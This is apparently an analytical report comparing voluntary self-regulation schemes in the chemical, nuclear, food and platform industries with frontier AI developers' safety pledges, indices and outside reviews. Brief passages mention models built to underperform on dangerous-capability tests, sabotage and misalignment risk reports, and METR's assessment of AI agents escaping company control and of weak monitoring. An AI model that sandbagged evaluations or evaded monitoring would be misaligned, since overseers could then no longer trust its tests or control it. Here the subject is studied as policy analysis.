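By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75 percent of Responsible Care's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, according to an estimate cited in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). In 2002 the association announced a new management system that independent auditors would certify. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007.

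When Lenox presented the research again in 2002, an industry representative replied that the association had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in an article for Tuck School of Business that, according to a federal report, the research played a direct role in improving the programme.

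Two studies have since tested whether certification worked, and neither found an effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies could have missed a small effect, and a programme that had already prevented many accidents would have had less room to improve.

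The most likely explanation is that certification did not require any particular level of emissions. Auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, so a company with high emissions could pass if its paperwork was good.

The American Chemistry Council now cites its members' safety record. *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) reports that injuries and illnesses per worker had fallen by more than 26 percent since 2017, and that members were three times as safe as the chemical industry overall. The council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and a 24 percent fall in the most serious category of process accidents since 2017.

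These figures are encouraging, but they don't separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joins. Members tend to be larger, and large companies may have safer plants anyway. The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports reductions since 2017 of 39 percent for sulphur oxides and 14 percent for greenhouse gases, but both figures measure emissions relative to production. Total emissions fall by less if production grows.

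### The 33/50 programme

Under its 33/50 programme, EPA asked companies in 1991 to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. The name came from the national targets of a 33 percent cut by 1992 and a 50 percent cut by 1995, both measured from 1988. Companies set their own goals, and EPA's *The 33/50 Program* records that some promised to eliminate their releases entirely. EPA offered certificates and good publicity but did not penalise companies that refused to join, dropped out or missed their goals.

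The country reached the 50 percent target in 1994, a year early, and by 1995 releases had fallen by 55 percent, according to the programme's final report (EPA, 1999). The 1,294 companies that joined were only 13 percent of those eligible, but they produced more than 60 percent of the releases in 1988. By 1995 they had cut their releases by 64 percent, compared with 40 percent for companies that did not join.

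Much of that difference predates the programme. The table gives releases in millions of pounds from EPA's report, with yearly rates calculated from them.

| | 1988 | 1990 | 1995 | Average yearly fall, 1988 to 1990 | Average yearly fall, 1990 to 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that joined | 935 | 743 | 338 | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| Companies that did not | 562 | 522 | 335 | 3.6% | 8.5% |

EPA sent its first invitations in March 1991. Before then, the companies that later joined were already cutting releases by 7 percentage points a year more than the others. During the programme, that gap narrowed to 6 points. On this simple comparison, joining made no difference. The comparison may understate the programme's effect, because companies that had already made the easiest cuts might have slowed down without it.

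The choice of 1988 as a baseline let companies count reductions they had already made, and 28 percent of the total fall came before the end of 1990. Another fifth came from 1,1,1-trichloroethane, an ozone-damaging solvent that the United States had agreed to stop producing by 1996 under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Bi and Khanna (2008) point out in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* that companies also expected new federal limits, because Congress had listed the programme's chemicals as hazardous air pollutants in 1990. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994) had already concluded that not all of the reductions could be credited to the programme.

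EPA reasonably replied that, even without the two chemicals covered by the ozone treaty, releases of the chemicals on its list fell by 50 percent between 1988 and 1995. From 1990 to 1995 they fell by 40 percent, compared with 25 percent for other chemicals in the inventory. Something was therefore affecting the targeted chemicals in particular, which could have been the programme or the expected limits on air pollution.

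Of the 779 companies whose individual goals EPA could measure, 186 missed them. Those 186 had promised to cut 54 million pounds but cut only 14 million, and their releases rose slightly after 1990. The other 593 cut far more than they had promised, which suggests that many of their goals were easy.

Economists disagree about how much of the fall the programme caused. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that chemical companies joined for public recognition and to avoid future legal costs, and that members then cut their releases more. Vidovic and Khanna (2007) found that this effect disappeared once they allowed for earlier reductions and general trends. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, studied a wider range of industries and found an effect.

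These studies disagree partly because most of them treated every plant of a participating company as a participant. Bi and Khanna found that only 1,033 of 5,832 such plants had made a commitment of their own. Across the 12,463 plants they studied, releases fell 35 percent faster per year at participating plants than at others, though only plants that joined in the first year made significantly larger cuts. If other plants cut releases by 8.5 percent a year, their releases would fall by 36 percent over five years, and those of participating plants would fall by 46 percent. Even this favourable estimate implies that most of the fall at participating plants would have happened anyway.

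Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, found no effect when they compared plants that had made commitments with other plants owned by the same 197 companies. But if a company's promise led it to cut pollution at all its plants, this comparison would miss the benefit.

The programme may also have influenced companies that refused to join, since EPA wrote to thousands of them. A company that gets a letter from a regulator knows it is being watched, even if it never replies. In 2007 Ohio invited its 100 largest emitters to join a later scheme, the Tox-Minus Initiative, and 44 did. Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, found that being invited led to a significant fall in air emissions whether or not a plant joined.

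### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

INPO's inspections are much more intrusive than anything in Responsible Care. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches people at work, reports what it finds and gives the plant a rating. INPO presents the ratings to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose businesses the plant endangers. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the scheme *Hostages of Each Other*, because a serious accident at one plant could close them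 all.

A poor rating can also cost money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The insurer requires its members to belong to INPO.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up this system with its power to license reactors and shut them down. Rees described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox write that, by the time of their study, INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

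The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the regulator, the NRC. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the directors of the plant's owner to condemn its management, and the company's chief executive soon left, partly because of pressure from other companies.

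Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, and American reactors did have far fewer emergency shutdowns by the end of the 1980s. INPO's contribution to that drop is hard to isolate. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly all companies tend to adopt a scheme at once, which leaves no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience.

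The nuclear industry was also unusually well suited to self-regulation because it had few companies and regulation limited competition between them. When Rees was writing, most companies could pass the cost of safety on to customers who had no other supplier. Several states later opened their electricity markets to competition, so his findings may apply less well to plants there.

INPO keeps its reports and ratings confidential, on the grounds that plant staff will speak more openly if their words won't be made public. An arm of Public Citizen sued the NRC for copies of INPO reports that the agency held. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them, because the industry had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them.

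This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check the quality of the inspections. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had been growing for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it. Still, INPO's results reach the people best able to act on them: rival executives, insurers and, in serious cases, the regulator. That may do more than publicity to keep companies to their promises.

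### Salt reduction in England

Most of the salt people eat in Britain is already in their food when they buy it. In 2003 the government's scientific advisers recommended that adults eat no more than 6 grams a day on average, below the 9.5 grams that a survey had measured in 2000–01. The Food Standards Agency, an independent government body, asked manufacturers and retailers to use less salt.

The agency set targets for about 85 kinds of food in 2006 and tightened them in 2009. It tracked companies' progress and ran advertisements warning the public about salt. The targets were voluntary, but companies knew that doing too little could lead ministers to legislate. A target for each kind of food also reassured companies that their rivals' bread or soup would become less salty at the same time. By 2011 the salt in packaged bread had fallen by about a fifth, and adults were eating 8.1 grams of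 salt a day.

In 2010 a new government moved responsibility for nutrition in England to the Department of Health. In March 2011 it launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which companies chose which pledges to sign and reported on their own progress. The salt targets stayed, but ministers presented the deal as an alternative to regulation, which weakened the threat of regulation if companies missed the targets.

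Laverty and colleagues (2019) estimated the health effects of this change by comparing trends in salt intake before and after 2011. They used intake measured from 24-hour urine samples, which are more reliable than asking people what they eat. Men's daily intake fell by 0.20 grams a year before 2011 and by 0.11 grams a year afterwards. For women, the annual fall slowed from 0.12 to 0.07 grams. Using a simulation of the English population, they estimated that the slower decline led to about 9,900 more cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 more cases of stomach cancer between 2011 and 2018 than if the earlier trend had continued.

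The change in trend is better supported than the number of illnesses. The study had no comparison country, and national surveys measured salt intake in only a few years, so the estimated trends depend on few data points. The study also assumed that intake would have kept falling at the old rate. Companies usually make the cheapest cuts first, so some slowing was likely under any policy.

It is also unclear when the slowdown began. The official survey for 2018–19 put average salt intake at 8.4 grams and found only one clear drop, between 2005–06 and 2008–09. If that is right, progress had stalled before the Responsibility Deal began, and the deal could be blamed only for failing to restart it, not for causing the slowdown.

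The Responsibility Deal lapsed in 2015. In 2018 Public Health England, the agency then in charge, reported that the industry had met 52 percent of its salt targets for 2017. Retailers had met 73 percent of theirs and manufacturers 37 percent. The government set new voluntary targets in 2020, to be met by 2024.

To reduce sugar consumption, the government treated two parts of the same industry differently. It asked companies to cut the sugar in foods such as biscuits and cereals by 20 percent between 2015 and 2020, and they cut it by 3.5 percent. For soft drinks, it announced a tax that rose with sugar content, and the sugar in the drinks concerned fell by 46 percent. Sugar is easier to replace in a drink than in a biscuit, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

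### The European code on disinformation

The European Commission, the EU's executive, persuaded Facebook, Google, Twitter and other companies to sign a Code of Practice on Disinformation in October 2018. The companies promised to cut off advertising money to sites that spread disinformation, close fake accounts and label political advertisements. A panel of media organisations, academics and fact-checkers that the Commission had consulted complained that the code had no measurable objectives or means of enforcement.

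The first reports confirmed this. In early 2019, before the European Parliament elections, the Commission asked the largest platforms to report every month. It complained that they described their policies but gave too little data to show whether the policies worked. Its 2020 assessment found that companies applied the code unevenly and lacked common indicators. Companies also controlled what data researchers could see. EPA could require factories to report figures for each chemical, but no law yet gave the Commission a similar power over social networks.

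A much longer code replaced the first in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 measures. The largest platforms now had to report twice a year, with figures for each country, but each company still chose which measures to sign up to.

Twitter's first report under the new code was much thinner than those of its rivals, and the Commission said so publicly in February 2023. Elon Musk had bought the company the previous October and cut most of its staff. In May 2023 Twitter, soon to be renamed X, left the code. There was no penalty for leaving, and public criticism failed because Musk did not mind it.

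By then the EU had passed the Digital Services Act, which from August 2023 required the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, including disinformation. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. These duties still applied to X after its departure. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros under the act for misleading verification badges and obstructing access to data, not for disinformation.

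In February 2025 the Commission recognised the disinformation code under the act, with effect from July 1. Signing is still voluntary, but regulators can now use the code as a benchmark for judging whether a platform is reducing its risks, and independent auditors must check whether signatories keep their commitments. The EU has also built a voluntary code into its law on general-purpose AI.

Giving the code legal weight also made signing it more burdensome. In January 2025, shortly before the recognition, Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to its search results or YouTube videos, as the 2022 code had envisaged. Companies will promise more when breaking a promise has no consequences, so a shorter list of commitments that auditors check could still be more useful than the old one.

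There is little evidence on whether any version of the code has reduced disinformation. In September 2023 the company TrustLab published a pilot study of six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain. It found that disinformation was easiest to come across on X. The study covered only one period, so it cannot show whether the other platforms did better because of the code.

### Features and results

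Inspection seems to help only if the inspectors look at the outcome that matters and someone can act on what they find. Responsible Care's auditors did not judge emissions. EPA had excellent data on releases, but companies could ignore their 33/50 goals without consequence. INPO's inspectors watched nuclear plants at work, and a regulator could close a plant.

Five schemes are too few to show which feature matters most, especially because INPO had nearly all the features. The schemes with the strongest oversight are the hardest to evaluate because no comparable companies remained outside them. Where a scheme's rules changed, the table lists each period separately.

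| Scheme | Who checked | Cost of falling short | Law behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before 2005 | Companies assessed themselves | None in practice | General fear of regulation after Bhopal | No sign of lower emissions than non-members; probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Outside auditors, but only of management systems | Loss of certification | Laws already covered most of the original codes | No detectable further effect |
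| 33/50, 1991 to 1995 | EPA, using compulsory public data | None | Ozone treaty and expected limits on air pollution | Target met early; estimates of the programme's share range from nothing to a modest part |
| INPO, since 1979 | Inspection teams with staff from other plants | Pressure from other executives, higher premiums, referral to the NRC | A regulator that can close plants | Fewer emergency shutdowns; INPO's share unknown |
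| English salt targets, to 2010 | Food Standards Agency | Bad publicity and possible legislation | A credible threat | Intake fell from 9.5 grams to about 8 |
| English salt targets, 2011 to 2015 | Companies reported on themselves | None | A weak threat | Little further progress |
| Disinformation code, 2018 to 2022 | Platforms reported on themselves | Public criticism | A law under discussion | Too little data to judge |
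| Disinformation code, from July 2025 | Independent auditors | Possible fines if a platform also breaches the act | Digital Services Act | Too early to judge; some platforms have promised less |

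## What frontier AI developers have promised and how far they have kept it

Frontier AI developers have made safety promises to governments on three main occasions: at the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and in Paris in November 2026. Several have also written detailed safety rules for themselves. The AI promises are much broader than the carmakers' pledge, which had a braking test, a percentage and deadlines. They are also vaguer about what counts as keeping them, so judging the record takes more interpretation.

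### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In short, the companies promised to:

1. test their models by red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find out what harm it could do
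2. share information about risks with other companies and governments
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it
4. reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
6. report publicly on what their models can do, their limits and their safety tests
7. research the risks to society
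8. apply AI to society's greatest challenges

None of the eight commitments has a deadline or a numerical target. Some are so broad that it is hard to imagine a company breaking them. In the seventh, for example, companies "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children.

The commitments also leave out many models. The July version covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. Both versions exempt a new model that is no more powerful than its developer's best existing one, however many people use it.

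The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but it did not undo the commitments.

### How sixteen companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the fullest check on these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence.

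Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76 percent), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. This initial agreement was only moderate, because companies earned about half of the available points and two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

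| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% to 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 53 percent. The six highest-scoring companies all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September. The July group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues think the gap is more likely because the commitments suited those companies' businesses better. Scale AI, for instance, mainly supplies data to other developers, so a promise to protect its own models is less relevant to its business.

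Scores varied even more between promises. The table gives average scores for four of the eight. The figure for sharing information is the average score across its four indicators.

| Promise | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies that make no such models got full marks; the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Sharing information | 53% | All sixteen belonged to a suitable forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic met the test for sharing with government |
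| Rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero, and none got full marks |

Companies did best where keeping a promise also helped them sell a product. All sixteen described what their models could do, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested their models for all the dangers listed in the red-teaming commitment.

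A zero means that the researchers found no adequate published evidence, not that the company broke its promise. The companies had promised to publish information only under the sixth commitment. They also have good reason not to disclose how they protect model weights, because the details could help a thief. But for each weight-security indicator, at least one company had published evidence, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

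The method can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, whatever else the company was doing. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also can't show what the promises changed. A company that would have described its model's abilities anyway earns the same point as one that did so because it had promised the White House it would. The carmakers' yearly figures had the same problem, but they at least showed each company's progress from year to year. The White House set up no way for AI companies to report how they were carrying out their commitments.

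### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The next set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, included a deadline. Sixteen companies signed them at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu (now called Z.ai). 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's best-known developers, did not sign.

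Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which the risks from a model would become intolerable. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

The first promise is easy to check, and it led to several new frameworks. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris summit, lists new ones from Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and an updated one from Google DeepMind. By March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, had counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Eight of the twenty signatories had therefore missed the deadline.

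In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, reported in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Z.ai still had no published safety framework. It also urged Mistral to publish a full one.

The promise not to build or release a dangerous model is much harder to check, because each company sets its own thresholds. All twenty carmakers had to pass the same braking test. Two AI companies with equally dangerous models can make different decisions and both keep the promise. A company can also raise its threshold before a model reaches it.

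### What a safety framework contains

Most frameworks follow roughly the same steps. The developer names the dangers it is worried about and, for each one, describes the ability that would make a model dangerous. It then tests its models for signs of that ability. If a model reaches that threshold, the developer must add safeguards, which usually means making the model harder to misuse and its weights harder to steal. Someone in the company then decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

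Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI releases such a model. At the "Critical" threshold, which covers more extreme abilities, it requires safeguards during development as well.

The word "meaningful" is difficult to apply. A tester can tell whether a car has stopped before hitting a dummy, but no one can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon. Developers instead rely on substitutes, such as written questions, harmless laboratory tasks and trials comparing novices with and without the model. Experts can disagree about how well these predict a real attack.

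The table compares three frameworks. The dangers listed for Anthropic are those in its August 2026 risk report. "Misalignment" means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) |
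| Main dangers | Misalignment, automated research, chemical and biological weapons | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| What the Future of Life Institute wants changed | Replace descriptive thresholds with numerical ones; restore the promise to pause | Stop leaders from overriding the internal Safety Advisory Group | Make clear who can stop a release without the executives' agreement |

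The institute's last two criticisms are both about how a framework can require a careful process and still leave the final decision to the people who most want to release the model. Future of Life Institute reviewers also found that frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits.

Numerical thresholds would make the promises easier to check, but wouldn't necessarily make the models safer. A developer could choose a test that its models pass easily, or design a model to do badly on questions that test for dangerous capabilities. The carmakers' 10 mph threshold was clear but very low.

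### How developers have loosened their promises

Companies can revise their frameworks whenever they like, and since 2025 several have made their promises depend on what rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

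OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unprotected system would raise the risk for everyone and leave OpenAI's own safeguards less able to reduce it. Google DeepMind made a similar argument in its February 2025 framework. It wrote that its precautions would protect society only if all relevant organisations took similar ones, and that its decision to adopt them might depend on whether others did.

Since 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause training if it could not make its models safe enough. Version 3.0 of its policy, released in February 2026, dropped that promise and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors continued. Instead, the new policy committed Anthropic to publish regular risk reports and get outside reviews of some of them.

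A rival's carelessness is a plausible reason to relax safeguards against misuse, but a poor reason to relax safeguards against losing control of a model. Suppose a rival's unprotected model gives terrorists a 5 percent chance of carrying out an attack. A second unprotected model may add almost no risk, because the same people could already use the first. But if each careless developer independently has a 5 percent chance of losing control of a model, two careless developers create a 9.75 percent chance of at least one such accident, nearly double the risk from one.

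If every company has a similar clause, the first to cut its precautions allows the others to cut theirs. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits how much it can cut, but it can cut further whenever the rival does.

The two-page summary of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Meta with these three as companies that have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. The index's reviewers accused the companies of "moving goalposts". Several of the companies have since said they would support a joint slowdown.

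Developers have also dropped promises unrelated to frontier models. In 2018, after employees protested against its work for the Pentagon, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and a more complex geopolitical landscape, as Wildeford recounts. Wildeford allows that the change may have been justified and that flexibility is one advantage of voluntary commitments, though that flexibility also lets companies leave whenever they like.

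None of these revisions clearly breaks the wording of the Seoul commitments, which let each company define its own thresholds. But they make the promises less reassuring, because the new versions allow a company to continue when rivals are close behind and stopping is expensive, which is when a pause matters most.

### Late reports, missing reports and promises kept

The sixth White House commitment was to publish a safety report for each significant new model within its scope. It set no deadline for publication, and companies have taken advantage of this.

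Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, but did not publish a model card, its usual short safety report, until April 16. Google told TechCrunch that it had not published one at first because the release was experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. Google had arranged outside testing, but people could use the model for three weeks without being able to read the results.

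OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it would not get one because it was not a frontier model. Whether that was consistent with the 2023 White House commitments depends on whether the word "current" in their text refers to 2023 or to the time of a model's release. GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4, which the text named as an example of the frontier, but it was not the most powerful model available in 2025.

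The clearest missed deadline was xAI's. In February 2025 it published only a draft framework and said it would produce a revised version within three months, but the final version did not appear until August. In July it released Grok 4, then its most powerful model, without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results until xAI published a model card in August.

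Companies have also kept some promises that imposed some burden on them. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards its policy required in that case. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed agreements giving the US government's AI safety institute direct access to their models for testing, which is why Wang and colleagues gave them the point for sharing information with government.

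Anthropic has sometimes acted before it had to. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models might act against the company's interests in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe, and judged it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic described the report as practice for obligations it might later take on, and published it with an internal review and a review by METR. A few months later, the company made such reports part of its policy.

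Holding back a powerful model is not always evidence that a framework works. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that the company released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public only in June. Anthropic showed real restraint, but a company may also restrict a model to avoid lawsuits, government intervention or embarrassment, and might do so without a written framework.

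### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies since 2024. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using public documents and a questionnaire. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, weighing the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades.

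The table compares the overall scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025). An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for preventing AI from escaping human control or causing human extinction.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
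| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower in 2026, and only Meta improved. Their average fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Some of that drop may come from the indicators on safety incidents and military use that the institute added to the index. Letter grades can also make small changes look larger than they are. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C by losing only 0.03 points.

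In both the index and the White House study, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do better than most of their competitors, but the two differ on how well these companies do. Anthropic scored 80 percent in the study but only a C+ in the index. The study gave credit for doing something that matched a promise, whereas the index's panel judged whether the company was doing enough.

What reviewers count as enough depends on how dangerous they think AI is. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its panellists share its worries. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether one or two harsh reviewers lowered a company's overall grade.

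Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. It told Axios that its customers can add their own safety controls and that outsiders can examine the models independently. This fairly answers some criticisms of its products, but it does not explain why Mistral still lacked a full framework after signing the Seoul commitments.

The questionnaire lets companies correct a misleading public record. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai completed it, and the other four did not. Those four may have received low grades partly because they disclosed little, but the public has no reason to assume that undisclosed precautions are good.

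Some of the progress the index records may not be voluntary. Companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, so a better framework in 2026 is weak evidence that promises alone work.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Outside reviewers can do better than either study if a company lets them see unpublished material. METR has tested this approach several times in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might escape their control. METR wrote that the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it noted.

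METR's reviews of Anthropic examine one company in more depth. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted copy and other material. Anthropic sent a revised version in March, and METR reviewed both versions, so the public could see how the company's case had changed during the review.

The next review was more critical. Anthropic had argued in February that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* responded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This criticism of the argument does not imply that the risk is high. In May METR (2026) published an updated review along with the original and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

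In August Anthropic published a new risk report covering the period up to July 15. It raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". On October 20, 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent one. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

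Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Scores based only on public documents miss such evidence. Wang and colleagues worried about the opposite problem, that companies might be doing good work in private and getting no credit for it.

METR's agreement is also less reassuring than it first appears. If the risk is low because the models have limited ability, it will rise as models improve unless safeguards improve too. A review of models from July 2026 is therefore weak evidence of the risk from models a year later.

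Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR see unflattering evidence and publish a critical verdict. But the arrangement still depends on Anthropic's cooperation, since METR cannot demand documents or stop a release. INPO's inspectors at nuclear plants, by contrast, had the backing of a strong regulator.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

The newest set of promises, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, covers independent testing among other subjects. Governments and companies agreed to it on November 9, 2026, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron, and his office published the text that evening (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

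The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI without explanation.

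*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the most important absences are the United States, China, Google and Meta. Neither list includes Amazon, xAI, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Nearly every carmaker joined the braking pledge, but several of the largest AI developers have not joined the Paris Call. Its members therefore face strong competitors that have not made the same promises.

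The text goes further than the earlier promises in some places. Developers commit to having ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The White House commitments mostly covered products released to the public, whereas many of the risks METR studied arise inside the companies. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make companies much easier to compare.

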